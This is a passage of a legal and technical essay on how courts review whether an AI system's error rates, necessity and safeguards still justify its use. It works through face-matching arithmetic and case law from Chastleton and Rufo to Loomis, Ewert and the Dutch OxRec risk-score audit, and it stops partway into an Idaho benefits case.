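# Can courts assess whether the technical conditions justifying an AI deployment still hold?

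## Technical conditions and how courts review them

Permission to use an AI system often depends on a technical condition, which is a factual claim about the system, such as its error rate or whether a safeguard works. For example, a police force says that its face-matching cameras rarely flag the wrong person. A prison service relies on a risk score because researchers found that it predicts reoffending. A developer releases a model because it refused to help with cyberattacks in tests. Permission that lasts only while the stated conditions hold is a condition-based authorization.

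A claim that an AI system meets the technical conditions for its deployment can be true when a regulator or judge accepts it and false a year later. Most courts judge a decision once, after somebody sues, and they seldom follow a system over time. But for a century they have dealt with laws and orders based on facts that later changed, such as a housing shortage and a forecast of jail numbers. A judge facing a dispute over AI would start from the rules developed in those cases.

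### Performance, necessity and safeguards

A performance condition is a claim that a system makes errors less often than a stated rate. The claim means little unless it specifies the type of error. For a camera that looks for wanted people, one common measure is the false positive rate, the share of people who should not be flagged whom the system flags anyway. The claim also needs validation, which means testing the tool on the population and task for which an agency uses it. Performance can worsen even if nobody changes the software. Engineers call this drift, a change in a system's performance over time because the data, the setting or the system has changed. For example, winter scarves can hide faces from a camera. A new arrest policy can change who goes to prison, and the prison's risk scores may then need re-norming, a recalculation of what they mean for the changed population. A software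 update has a faster effect, because the old test results then describe a version no longer in use. New uses have a similar effect, as when police move a camera from a well-lit station entrance to a dark street.

A necessity condition holds only if no less intrusive means would do the job. It can fail even while the system works as well as ever, because someone invents a less intrusive alternative or the danger shrinks. It can also fail when an update lets the system collect more than officials considered at the start, when police use a camera bought to find missing children to catch shoplifters, or when wanted people learn to fool the system, so that it intrudes without any benefit. Part of the judgment concerns values, since no test can settle how much intrusion a given benefit is worth.

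A safeguard condition is a claim that safeguards block misuse. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a system from causing harm or to keep people from misusing it. Because an adversary chooses the inputs, a filter that stops every attack the testers tried may still fail against one published the next day. An update to the underlying model can accidentally weaken the filter, and drift can weaken it slowly as users' language moves away from the examples engineers used to build it. A new use, such as connecting a chatbot to email and payments, creates routes to harm that the original tests didn't cover.

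### A camera in a crowd

Suppose a camera scans 100,000 people, 50 of whom the police want. It correctly flags 90% of the 50, or 45 people, and wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of everyone else, or about 100 people. So 45 of roughly 145 alerts are correct, or 31%. The police could say that 99.9% of innocent passers-by trigger no alert, a person whom officers stop could say that most alerts are wrong, and both would be telling the truth.

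| Situation | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| As first tested | 45 | about 100 | 31% |
| False positive rate doubles to 2 in 1,000 | 45 | about 200 | 18% |
| Same camera, only 10 wanted people in the crowd | 9 | about 100 | 8% |

Doubling the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.2% cuts the share of correct alerts from under a third to under a fifth, though the change looks trivial on a datasheet. In the last row, the camera does not change, so a permission whose only condition was the false positive rate would still hold, even though more than nine in ten alerts would be wrong.

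False alerts are also easier to monitor than misses. Officers who stop a person usually learn within minutes that the alert was false, so a log would reveal a doubling of false alerts almost at once, because chance alone typically moves a count of 100 by only about 10. The five wanted people who walk past unnoticed do not appear in the log. To measure those misses, the police have to send volunteers with known faces through the crowd.

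### How much testing a claim needs

Showing that a system rarely fails takes many trials. If a system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a tester needs enough failure-free trials to bring this chance down to 5%. That number is *n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*), or about 3/*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. For a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, the tester needs about 3,000 trials without an error, or about 4,700 trials if one error occurs.

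The arithmetic is valid only if the trials resemble real use and the system stays the same throughout. Strictly speaking, the count starts again after an update unless the developer can show that the change does not affect the result. The assumption of random sampling does not hold for safeguards, so three thousand refusals of ordinary bad requests are weak evidence that the system will refuse the request a skilled attacker will eventually write.

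### What a reviewing court looks at

Most challenges to official decisions lead to snapshot review, in which a court checks whether a decision was lawful on the facts at the time. In continuing review, a court or another body repeatedly checks whether the facts behind a permission are still true. The difference matters most for evidence. A US judge reviewing an agency's decision usually looks only at the administrative record, the documents the agency had when it decided. That record would not include a log of the AI system's false alerts from the following year.

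The practical reason for this is that no agency could ever finish a decision if every new fact gave litigants a right to a rehearing. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated this warning from the 1940s in *Vermont Yankee v. NRDC* (1978), which arose from the licensing of nuclear plants. The Court also told the appeals court to ask whether the agency's own proceedings justified its rule, and not to impose extra procedures that judges thought best. The warning is fair for a railway rate or a reactor permit, but it fits less well for software that its maker changes every few weeks, because the new facts may concern what is in effect a different product.

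The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence is inconclusive, as evidence about technical conditions often is. A developer might claim a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 and offer 1,000 trials without a failure as evidence. A system with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would produce the same result about 37% of the time. On this evidence, the developer would lose if it had to prove the claim, but the permission would stand if the challenger had to disprove it.

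Judges rely on experts for this sort of reasoning. In federal trials, they first screen an expert's method for reliability, and since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993) a technique's known error rate has been one of the factors. When review is confined to the record, a challenger's expert who has tested the current version of a system may never testify. A technical standard also does not automatically become the legal standard. In *Rufo v. Inmates of Suffolk County Jail* (1992), a dispute over crowding, the prisoners offered an architect's report that putting two men in a cell would breach professional standards. The U.S. Supreme Court repeated its earlier view that such standards can be instructive but do not set the constitutional minimum.

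If the challenger wins, the court has to choose a remedy. A declaration states that someone has broken the law and leaves the response to them. The English Court of Appeal gave this remedy in Bridges, a case on police facial recognition. Setting aside cancels the decision, and the agency usually has to decide again. An injunction orders someone to act or to stop. A court can move from one remedy to another, as happened in the Arizona schools litigation that ended in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Horne v. Flores* (2009). In 2000 a federal judge declared that Arizona's funding for pupils learning English in Nogales broke federal law. The court issued an injunction in 2001 and held the state in contempt in December 2005, with fines that rose from $500,000 to $2 million a day. The state ran up more than $20 million in fines before its legislature passed a new funding law, and an appeals court later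 cancelled the fines. Of the three remedies, an injunction gives a judge the strongest reason to re-examine the facts.

### Laws that outlast their facts

The leading American case on changed facts concerns rent control. In October 1919 Congress imposed rent control for two years in Washington, where war work had caused a housing shortage. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the law 5–4 as an emergency measure in *Block v. Hirsh* (1921). Congress extended the law in August 1921, and in May 1922 it declared that the emergency still existed and extended the law for two more years. Three months later the city's Rent Commission cut the rents at an apartment house called the Chastleton. The owners sued, arguing that the emergency was over.

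In *Chastleton Corp. v. Sinclair* (1924), Justice Holmes accepted that courts owe respect to a legislature's declaration about present facts, but wrote that a court may not "shut its eyes to an obvious mistake" when the law's validity depends on that declaration. He called the declaration "no more than prophecy" where it concerned the future. He added that a law that rests on certain facts may cease to operate when those facts change, even if it was valid when passed. As an example, he cited a fixed price for gas that the Court had upheld for earlier years and struck down for 1918 and 1919.

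The justices knew, as everyone in Washington did, that the government was hiring fewer people, and an affidavit described a good deal of new building. On that basis they said that if the only question were whether the law was in force *today*, they would have to answer no. But the order dated from 1922 and set rents from March of that year, so they sent the case back to a trial court to establish the condition of the city at different dates, and asked it to preserve the evidence. An AI case about past harm would raise the same difficulty. The court would need to know how the system performed in the month when it flagged the plaintiff, which is possible only if someone kept that version of the system and its logs.

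A week after the ruling, without waiting for the trial court, the House took up a proposed text declaring that the emergency "still exists" (Congressional Record, 1924). Expiry dates had required legislators to revisit the question, which most permissions do not, but legislators could still answer it without anyone measuring vacancies or rents.

Fourteen years later the Court confirmed the principle but narrowed its reach. *United States v. Carolene Products Co.* (1938) concerned a federal ban on shipping "filled milk", skimmed milk with vegetable fat in place of butterfat. Justice Stone wrote that a challenger may attack a law by showing that the facts behind it "have ceased to exist". But judges reviewing ordinary commercial regulation presume that supporting facts exist, and ask only whether any known or reasonably assumed facts would support the law. If the matter is "at least debatable",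 the legislature's choice stands, and neither judge nor jury may substitute their own view of the evidence. In a famous footnote, Stone suggested that the presumption might be weaker where a law affects specific constitutional rights or burdens minorities.

The later history of the milk ban shows how much a challenger has to disprove. By the time the case returned to the U.S. Supreme Court in 1944, the company was adding vitamins to its product, which addressed much of the original concern about nutrition. The justices upheld the convictions anyway, because shoppers might still mistake filled milk for real milk. In 1972, a federal trial court in Illinois finally held that changed circumstances had left the ban without a rational basis as applied to the same product. An AI law with several justifications would be similarly hard to overturn, since proof that an error rate had doubled would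 defeat only one of them.

### Court orders that outlast their facts

Courts have been more willing to reopen their own orders. The *Rufo* litigation began in 1971, when detainees in Boston sued over conditions in a jail built in 1848. In 1979 the officials agreed to a consent decree (a settlement that a court enforces as its own order) that provided for a new jail with 309 single rooms. The plan relied on a projection that the number of male prisoners would fall from 245 to 226, but the number rose. The judge allowed a bigger jail in 1985, and in 1989, while the jail was still being built, the sheriff asked to put two men in each of 197 cells.

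The trial judge refused, applying an old test that required a "grievous wrong". The U.S. Supreme Court replaced that test for orders that reform public institutions. Whoever wants the order changed must prove a significant change in facts or law, and the new terms must fit that change. A party usually cannot rely on events that it actually foresaw when it agreed to the order. The majority said that judges owe officials no deference on whether the facts have changed. Deference means accepting an official body's judgment, within limits, instead of substituting the court's own. Officials' views carry significant weight only later, when the court decides how to carry out a modification. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has since stressed that the party must also have made a reasonable effort to comply with the order.

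A footnote in *Rufo* suggests that monitoring alone may not solve the problem. The prisoners' side and the trial judge had received daily population figures during the litigation, but there was no agreed threshold at which anyone had to act. Nobody had shown alarm at the figures, and the majority took this as a sign that the overcrowding was not reasonably foreseeable.

*Horne* took the same test further. The lower courts had asked whether Arizona now spent enough extra money on pupils learning English, because the 2000 judgment had faulted that spending. The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to four, that they should have asked whether the state was still violating federal law, which required "appropriate action" to overcome language barriers. Spending was one means of doing that. The lower courts also needed to consider a new teaching method, a new federal education law, management reforms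 in Nogales and a general rise in school funding. The state officials seeking relief still carried the burden of proof.

Kelley (2016) concludes in *Saving 60(b)(5)* that *Horne* made it easier for state and local institutions to get out of such orders. An operator that misses its stated error rate may likewise argue that better-trained staff now catch the mistakes, so the purpose of the technical condition is met. Sometimes that will be true. The argument is weaker for a private developer, however, because the *Horne* majority relied heavily on the need to return control of schools and budgets to elected state officials.

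### A duty to look again

In these American cases, judges responded to a party who brought new facts to court, whereas the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Kalkar Case 1* (1978) placed a duty on the legislature itself. Germany's Atomic Energy Act allowed a license only if the operator took every precaution necessary "in the light of existing scientific knowledge and technology". A farmer who lived within a mile of a planned plutonium-fueled fast breeder reactor at Kalkar sued to have its license revoked. The constitutional court had to decide whether parliament should have set more concrete rules for such a dangerous technology.

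The court upheld the Act. It added that if new and unforeseen developments cast doubt on the basis of a law, the constitution may oblige the legislature to reconsider whether to keep the law, and that all state bodies must try to recognize possible dangers in time. The judges thought taking evidence on the future of breeder technology would serve little purpose, and they left the political branches to decide when a danger had become probable enough to require action.

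The most useful part of the ruling for AI is its account of how to write a technical standard. If a law refers to generally recognized technical rules, a court need only find out what most practitioners think, but the standard lags behind the technology. A reference to the state of the art keeps up better but leaves judges with harder facts to establish. The Atomic Energy Act went further by referring to current science, and the court praised this open wording as a "dynamic protection" of fundamental rights because officials would have to keep adjusting safety measures. By contrast, any court can check a fixed limit of 1 false alert in 1,000, but that limit may be out of date within a year.

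*The Fast Breeder SNR 300*, a history of the project, reports that builders finished the reactor in 1985 but it never ran, because the state government withheld the start-up license after its governing party turned against nuclear energy. The project ended in 1991. A state that changes its nuclear policy may also have to compensate operators. When Germany sped up its exit from nuclear power in 2011, the German Federal Constitutional Court upheld most of the change but objected that the law gave operators no compensation for investments they had made in reliance on the extra output the state had granted them only a year before.

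### Deference, and the reasons an agency must give

The strongest American statement of judicial restraint also came from a dispute over nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had told its licensing boards to assume that buried waste would release nothing harmful into the environment. An appeals court rejected this "zero release" assumption, but the Supreme Court reversed 8–0 in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Co. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). Justice O'Connor wrote that the Commission was making predictions within its own field "at the frontiers of science", where a court "must generally be at its most deferential". It helped that the Commission had disclosed the uncertainty and, as Ballotpedia's summary of the case notes, had estimated the risks conservatively. The decision followed more than ten years of rulemaking and litigation (Environmental Law Reporter, 1983),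 which is an argument against having judges reopen such questions often.

O'Connor contrasted predictions of this kind with "simple findings of fact", and technical conditions can involve either. The number of false alerts last month is a finding of fact, and a court has little reason to defer to an agency that has not counted them. Whether a model's safeguards will hold against next year's attackers is a prediction. *Environmental Decisionmaking*, a law review note on the same litigation, objected to special deference even for predictions, arguing that setting a standard of proof mixes technical judgment with ethical choice. That objection has force, because deciding that 3,000 clean trials are enough means deciding how much risk other people should bear, and statistical skill gives an agency no special authority to decide that.

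Eighteen days after *Baltimore Gas*, the U.S. Supreme Court limited that deference in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). Federal regulators had required automatic seat belts or airbags in new cars, then dropped the requirement after a change of government. They also cited changed facts. According to the opinion, the agency had expected in 1977 that 60% of new cars would have airbags, but by 1981 manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99%, and drivers could simply detach most of those belts. The justices did not dispute the change, but they held that an agency "must examine the relevant data" and explain its choice, and that the same standard applies to withdrawing a safety rule as to adopting one. As Pierce (2026) summarizes the ruling, the agency had failed to consider an alternative to repeal and had relied on a finding that the evidence contradicted.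 An obvious alternative was to require airbags. Four justices, led by Rehnquist, dissented in part because they thought a new administration was entitled to reassess costs and benefits.

Under *State Farm*, a judge reviewing an AI permission could ask whether officials considered the error data they had and whether their reasons matched it, but could not pick a better threshold. Bolinder (2026), in *Dodging Chevron's Redux*, adds that courts must first decide, without deference, whether a statute gave the agency the power to act at all, so some disputes will end before the court considers the error rate. Even a successful challenge can take years to produce a new rule. After *State Farm*, the seat-belt regulators had to reconsider their decision, and according to a later U.S. Department of Justice brief, manufacturers began to phase in a new standard in September 1986, more than three years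 after the ruling.

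## Risk scores in sentencing and prisons: Loomis and Ewert

A risk score estimates how likely a person is to commit another crime. Most risk scores are actuarial, meaning that the developer calculates how often people with certain characteristics reoffended in the past and applies that rate to new people who share them. Judges, prison officials and probation officers use the scores in decisions about liberty. The supreme courts of Wisconsin and Canada each heard a case in which an agency used scores that nobody had shown to work for the people being scored, and the two courts reached different results.

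### How developers build and test a score

Developers start with people who left prison or came under supervision some years ago, because they can look up who has since reoffended. They record what officials knew about each person at the time, such as age, earlier arrests and drug use. Then they calculate the weights that best separate the people who reoffended from those who did not. In logistic regression, a common method, the predicted chance of reoffending is

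p = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

Each x is an answer about the person, each b is the weight of that answer, and a sets the general level of risk. Software then usually sorts the result into a band. Dutch probation officers used one such tool, OxRec, from 2018 until their organizations paused it in February 2026. It uses 13 characteristics to estimate the chance of a new offense within two years, and a chance between 30% and 50% counts as medium risk. Other tools report a rank instead. On a scale of one to ten, an 8 often means the person scored higher than about 70% of a comparison group, called the norm group.

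Researchers validate a risk score by applying it to people whose later record they already know. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), describes the two usual measures. The area under the curve (AUC) measures how well the score ranks people. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The inspectorate calls 0.6 to 0.7 "limited" and 0.7 to 0.8 "reasonable". Calibration measures whether the predicted percentages are right. If 100 people each have a predicted 20% chance of reoffending, about 20 should reoffend, and if only 10 do, the tool overestimates the risk.

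A tool can rank people well and still exaggerate everyone's risk. In the formula above, lowering *a* by 0.5 would cut a prediction of 27% to 18% without changing anyone's rank. This adjustment is easy, but it doesn't correct weights that fit the new population badly. Re-norming doesn't correct them either. If a new arrest policy means that prisoners have longer records, someone who ranked 8 against the old norm group may now be average. Re-norming would correct the rank, but it would not show whether a long record still predicts reoffending as strongly as before.

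The weights can also be wrong for one group within a population. Unemployment may be weak evidence about a person who lives where hardly anyone has a job, and a person's number of arrests partly depends on how heavily police patrol their neighborhood. A developer whose data came mostly from other people would not notice, because good results for the majority can hide these errors.

### A sentence in Wisconsin

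Prosecutors in La Crosse, Wisconsin, accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without the owner's consent. His pre-sentence report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that the state's corrections department had adopted in 2012. He scored as high risk on all three scales, for pretrial, general and violent reoffending. The report cautioned against using the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The prosecutor nevertheless cited them as a factor in the sentence, and the judge mentioned them when he ruled out probation. The judge sentenced Loomis to a total of six years in prison and five years of supervision.

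In the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that using COMPAS risk scores at his sentencing violated his right to due process in three ways. He could not test the scores' accuracy because the developer, Northpointe, treated the weighting of the factors as a trade secret. He had a right to an individual sentence, but the scores described a group. COMPAS also took gender into account.

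All the justices who took part voted against Loomis. They reasoned that he could check the report's 21 questions and answers about his criminal history and could challenge the scores with other evidence. In their view, a judge who weighed the scores along with other factors was still giving an individualized sentence. They also concluded that using gender made the predictions more accurate and that Loomis had not proved the judge relied on gender.

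The court's answer on accuracy is the weakest of these. A defendant who confirms that the form correctly lists 12 arrests still cannot tell whether they should raise the score by one point or by four. Loomis also argued that COMPAS would fail the *Daubert* test for expert evidence, but the court did not consider this because the rules of evidence do not apply at sentencing. So a judge could use the scores to help choose a sentence even if they would have been too unreliable to be admitted at trial.

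The accuracy of COMPAS did not affect the outcome. The trial judge said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin accepted this. Loomis's lawyer had conceded that he would not be challenging the sentence if the judge had never mentioned COMPAS.

### What the Wisconsin justices knew about COMPAS

The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and none of it came from Wisconsin. A 2007 study for California's prison system found "no sound evidence" that COMPAS predicted reoffending among the state's prisoners. A second California study, in 2010, found it reliable. The scale for general reoffending reached the conventional standard of 0.70, but the scale for violence did not. New York found its accuracy satisfactory in 2012. Justice Abrahamson, who wrote separately, cited research in which a model using only gender, age, age at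 first arrest and number of earlier arrests did as well as COMPAS. Loomis's expert, the psychologist David Thompson, testified that a sentencing court did not know whether COMPAS compared a defendant with people from Wisconsin, New York or California.

In a footnote, the majority wrote that it was "not in a position to evaluate" the scientific reliability of the studies it cited. Abrahamson was blunter about how little the court understood. At oral argument, the justices repeatedly asked both lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief on the tool's history and accuracy, but the court refused it without giving a reason. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake. She acknowledged that Northpointe had an obvious commercial interest. But the majority relied on the company's published guide anyway, and a brief would at least have given the lawyers something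 to contest.

The justices also cited a recent investigation of COMPAS by the news organization ProPublica, according to its report on the ruling, *State High Court Rules On Crime Predictor* (2016). ProPublica had analyzed data on 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. It found that the scores wrongly rated black defendants as higher risk far more often than white defendants, and wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The invented example in the table shows how such a dispute can continue even if both sides calculate correctly. Each group has 1,000 people, and in both groups 60% of those labeled high-risk reoffend, compared with 20% of those labeled low-risk.

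| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Labeled high risk | 500 | 250 |
| Labeled high risk and reoffended | 300 | 150 |
| Labeled low risk | 500 | 750 |
| Labeled low risk and reoffended | 100 | 150 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 600 (33%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Share of reoffenders labeled low risk | 100 of 400 (25%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A developer could truthfully say the labels are equally reliable for both groups, even though a person in group A who never reoffends is more than twice as likely to be labeled high-risk as a person in group B who never reoffends. The difference arises because more people in group A reoffend, and better software would not necessarily remove it. A court that wanted to set a limit on errors would first have to decide which of these figures should be equal. The Wisconsin justices did not have to decide, since Loomis had brought no equal-protection claim.

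### Warnings, but nobody to do the monitoring

The Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to keep using COMPAS within limits. The scores may not determine whether a person goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and they may not be the decisive factor in whether the person can live safely under supervision. A judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. The court then ordered that every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score carry a written notice of these limits and the following warnings:

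- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs factors and calculates scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether the scores disproportionately class minority offenders as higher risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a validation study for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming because populations change.
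- Northpointe developed COMPAS for the corrections department's decisions on treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The fourth warning correctly describes drift and its remedy, but the court did not make anyone responsible for applying it. The majority wrote that "the justice system" must continuously assess these tools, and that jurisdictions using them must have the capacity to monitor their accuracy. It said the notice should be updated as new data appeared, but did not say who should update it. It set no date for a Wisconsin study and no level of accuracy below which judges would have to stop using the scores. The court did not assign the work even to the corrections department, the obvious candidate, which had chosen COMPAS and held the records of the people scored.

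The warning goes to the sentencing judge, who can give the score less weight but cannot re-norm it. A judge who reads that COMPAS lacks a Wisconsin study cannot know how much less weight to give the score, because the missing study would have provided that information. Abrahamson wanted judges to evaluate the tool's strengths and weaknesses on the record in each case. That would have given appeal courts more to review, but hundreds of judges would still have had to assess the same software separately, using the same incomplete literature. As the order stands, the state could leave the study undone for decades, and COMPAS would remain lawful as long as the warning included that fact.

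### Five tools in Canadian prisons

Two years later, a prisoner in Canada won on a similar gap in the evidence. Jeffrey Ewert is Métis, a member of one of Canada's Indigenous peoples, and was serving two life sentences for murder and attempted murder. He had spent more than 30 years in federal custody. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018) concerned five tools that the Correctional Service of Canada, which runs the federal prisons, used to assess prisoners:

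| Tool | What it assesses |
|---|---|
| Hare Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R) | Psychopathy, and also the risk of reoffending |
| Violence Risk Appraisal Guide (VRAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Sex Offender Risk Appraisal Guide (SORAG) | Risk of violent reoffending |
| Static-99 | Chance of sexual and violent reoffending |
| Violence Risk Scale – Sex Offender (VRS-SO) | Risk of sexual reoffending, in connection with treatment |

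The trial judge found that results from some of these tools had influenced Ewert's security classification, the refusal of escorted absences from prison and the decision whether to recommend parole. Developers had built and tested the tools mostly on non-Indigenous people.

Each side called a psychologist. Stephen Hart testified for Ewert that the tools were more likely than not to work differently, to some degree, for Indigenous people, a problem he called cross-cultural variance. He could not say whether the effect was subtle and tolerable or profound and intolerable. Researchers had ways to find out, but nobody had completed the necessary analyses for these tools. A 2013 study suggested that the PCL-R did predict reoffending among Indigenous offenders, but Hart discounted it, partly because the sample was small. Marnie Rice testified for the government that the tools were valid and free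 of cultural bias. The judge mostly accepted Hart's evidence and found Rice's of little help.

The prison service had known of the concern since 2000, when Ewert filed his first grievance. It admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners and promised to get an outside opinion, but never did. In 2005 it closed his grievance and told him that a review was under way. Ewert went to court, and two federal courts dismissed his challenge in 2007 and 2008, in part because the review was still pending. By the trial in 2015 there was still no evidence that the service had finished it. The judges in the earlier rulings had, in effect, trusted the service to carry out the review itself. They set no deadline for it to report back, so Ewert had to go to trial and prove that nothing had happened.

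### Why the statute helped Ewert and the Charter did not

Canada's Corrections and Conditional Release Act requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that any information it uses about an offender is "as accurate, up to date and complete as possible". The government argued that this meant keeping correct records, so the service would comply if it copied a test score correctly into Ewert's file, even if the test was worthless. Two justices agreed, but the other seven held that "any information" includes the score itself. They noted that the government defended the tools on the ground that researchers could validate them scientifically, and saw this as a further reason to expect the service to check the tools' accuracy.

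The statutory claim depended on the burden of proof. The Federal Court of Appeal had required Ewert to show that the tools gave, or probably gave, false results for Indigenous people, and he could not, because the research did not exist. Under that rule the prison service would have benefited from its own failure to test. The Supreme Court of Canada held that Ewert had to prove only that the service had not taken reasonable steps, which might in practice require him to show some reason to doubt the information. Hart's evidence gave him one. The service had also studied other tools in response to similar concerns and stopped using them for Indigenous prisoners, so it could hardly argue that research was impossible. The majority also relied on a provision of the Act that requires the service to respect cultural differences and respond to the needs of Indigenous people. It noted that a biased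 tool could just as well underestimate a prisoner's risk, which would endanger the public.

Ewert lost under the Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of Canada's constitution that protects individual rights, because of the same missing research. To show that using the tools was arbitrary or too broad, he had to prove that it had no rational connection to the aim of predicting reoffending. A tool that predicts badly still has some connection to that aim, and Hart could not say that the bias was severe enough to destroy that connection. Ewert's equality claim failed because the evidence showed that the tools might be less accurate for Indigenous prisoners, but not that they overestimated those prisoners' risk. A challenger without access to data will usually find it easier to prove that an agency never tested a system than that the system is wrong.

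### What the declaration compelled

The Supreme Court of Canada declared that the prison service had broken its statutory duty. The court said that to keep using the tools, the service must at least research whether and to what extent they worked differently for Indigenous prisoners. Depending on the results, it might have to modify the tools, qualify how it used them or stop using them. This comes close to a condition-based authorization, although the court said it could not define precisely what the service had to do.

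The declaration did not cancel any past decision about Ewert. To challenge his security classification, for example, he would have to bring a separate case. The trial judge had temporarily barred the service from using the tools' results on Ewert, and had planned a final order extending the ban to other Indigenous prisoners until a study confirmed that the tools were reliable. The justices did not restore the temporary order or send the case back for a hearing on remedies. They set no deadline for the research and named nobody to receive the results, though a federal court in Idaho had already ordered testing in a dispute over a benefits formula. If the service again did nothing, a prisoner would have to sue again. The two dissenting justices objected even to the declaration, because they thought it bypassed the ordinary route for challenging official decisions and the deference that goes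 with it.

The two cases differ mainly in the duty that each man could invoke. Loomis challenged a single sentence, and the court reviewed the judge's reasons as they stood at sentencing. A later Wisconsin study showing that COMPAS was inaccurate would not have helped him, because the judge had said that the score made no difference. Ewert challenged a practice that was still going on. The prison service's duty applied to any information that it "uses", so the duty arose again with each use, and the central evidence was what officials had learned and failed to do over 15 years. But this continuing duty belonged to the prison service, and neither court monitored the tools after its judgment.

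*Ewert* also required less scientific knowledge of the judges. They had to decide whether there was credible doubt that the PCL-R predicts violence among Métis prisoners, whether the service knew of that doubt and whether it had done anything reasonable in response. They did not have to resolve the doubt themselves. Judges routinely answer such questions in negligence cases. The English Court of Appeal later took a similar approach in *Bridges*, relying on a public body's equality duty.

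### A fault in the Dutch probation software

A duty to validate a tool does not ensure that an agency has installed it correctly. OxRec had advantages over COMPAS. Its developers at Oxford University had published the formula, and researchers had tested it on Dutch offenders before the probation organizations adopted it in 2018. But when inspectors examined the program code in 2025, they found that the software had never calculated the scores correctly. *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* reports that the software used the detainee formula for non-detainees and vice versa, so it generally set the risk too low for detainees and too high for everyone else. It also gave drug problems a weight of 0.512 instead of the published 0.571. A third error put people who had spent less than six months in detention in the wrong category, but the swapped formulas happened to cancel it out.

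Disclosing the formula could not reveal these errors, because the published formula was correct and the errors were in the installed version. To find them, a defendant would have needed to recalculate his own score by hand, and a court would have needed a reason to ask for the code. If Northpointe had given Loomis its full formula, he could have criticized the weights but still not have been sure that Wisconsin's computers were using them.

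The inspectors also criticized the science behind the tool. The weights came from data on Swedish prisoners from 2001 to 2009, whereas the Dutch used OxRec on suspects and on convicted people who had never been detained. The Dutch defined 11 of the 13 characteristics differently. For example, they counted volunteering and caring for children as work, while the original data did not. The Dutch validation study had found that OxRec overestimated risk, and the developers responded by lowering everyone's result in the same way. Like lowering a in the formula above, this did not change the ranking, which was only "limited" among Dutch offenders, compared with "reasonable" among Swedish prisoners. The probation organizations had no consistent policy for later validation. They also used the Static-99R, a revised version of one of Ewert's five tools. Researchers had validated the Static-99R on Dutch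 sex offenders with data from 1995 to 2002.

The inspectors simulated all possible inputs to estimate the combined effect of the errors in the software and the method. For general reoffending, about 21% of cases landed in the wrong risk category, with 14% too low and 7% too high. For violent reoffending, about 6% did. These are shares of simulated cases, not of real people. The inspectors did not investigate how often an error changed the advice that a probation officer gave to a court. Officers could depart from the score if they gave reasons, but an internal podcast had told them that their judgment without OxRec was no better than tossing a coin, which is unlikely to have encouraged them to depart from it.

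The inspectorate warned the organizations in July 2025. They corrected the swapped formulas that autumn and paused OxRec on February 12, 2026, the day the state secretary for justice sent the report to parliament. In the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026), he wrote that nobody could establish afterward whether the errors had changed any advice, let alone a sentence, because nobody can reconstruct an officer's judgment. The justices in *Loomis* were less cautious and accepted a judge's own statement that the score had made no difference to him. The inspectors traced the fault back to 2018 using the program's version history, but there was no comparable record of how much weight officers had given the scores.

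The probation organizations plan to use OxRec again after a full check of the software, and they are investigating whether two of its inputs, neighborhood and income, lead to discrimination. The inspectorate recommended periodic validation, a new check of the code after every change and a progress report every six months. No court ordered any of these steps. The inspectorate, which could read the code and interview staff, found the fault without a defendant having to suspect it first.

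## A benefits formula in Idaho and teacher scores in Houston

Loomis could not see how his score was calculated, and nobody had done the research that Ewert needed. But a group of disabled adults in Idaho obtained the data behind the formula that set their benefits. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), they used it to persuade a federal judge that the formula was too unreliable to be constitutional. A year later, teachers in Houston won a ruling against a score that they had no way to check.

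### How Idaho set a budget

The Idaho plaintiffs qualified for care in an institution but lived at home or in the community, and Medicaid, the public health program for people with low incomes or disabilities, paid for their support. Each year the state's Department of Health and Welfare set a limit on what it would spend on each person. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) describes the process. An assessor visited the person, spoke to a relative or guardian and filled in a six-page form about needs such as feeding, mobility and nursing. Software then converted the answers into dollars:

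budget = constant + amount for answer 1 + amount for answer 2 + …

Some of the amounts were negative. For a plaintiff known as K.C., the software started with the 2011–12 constant of $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 because of her age and added $8,881.87 because of her living situation, which made $30,167.94. Her other answers changed the total further, and she had to plan a year of services within the final amount.

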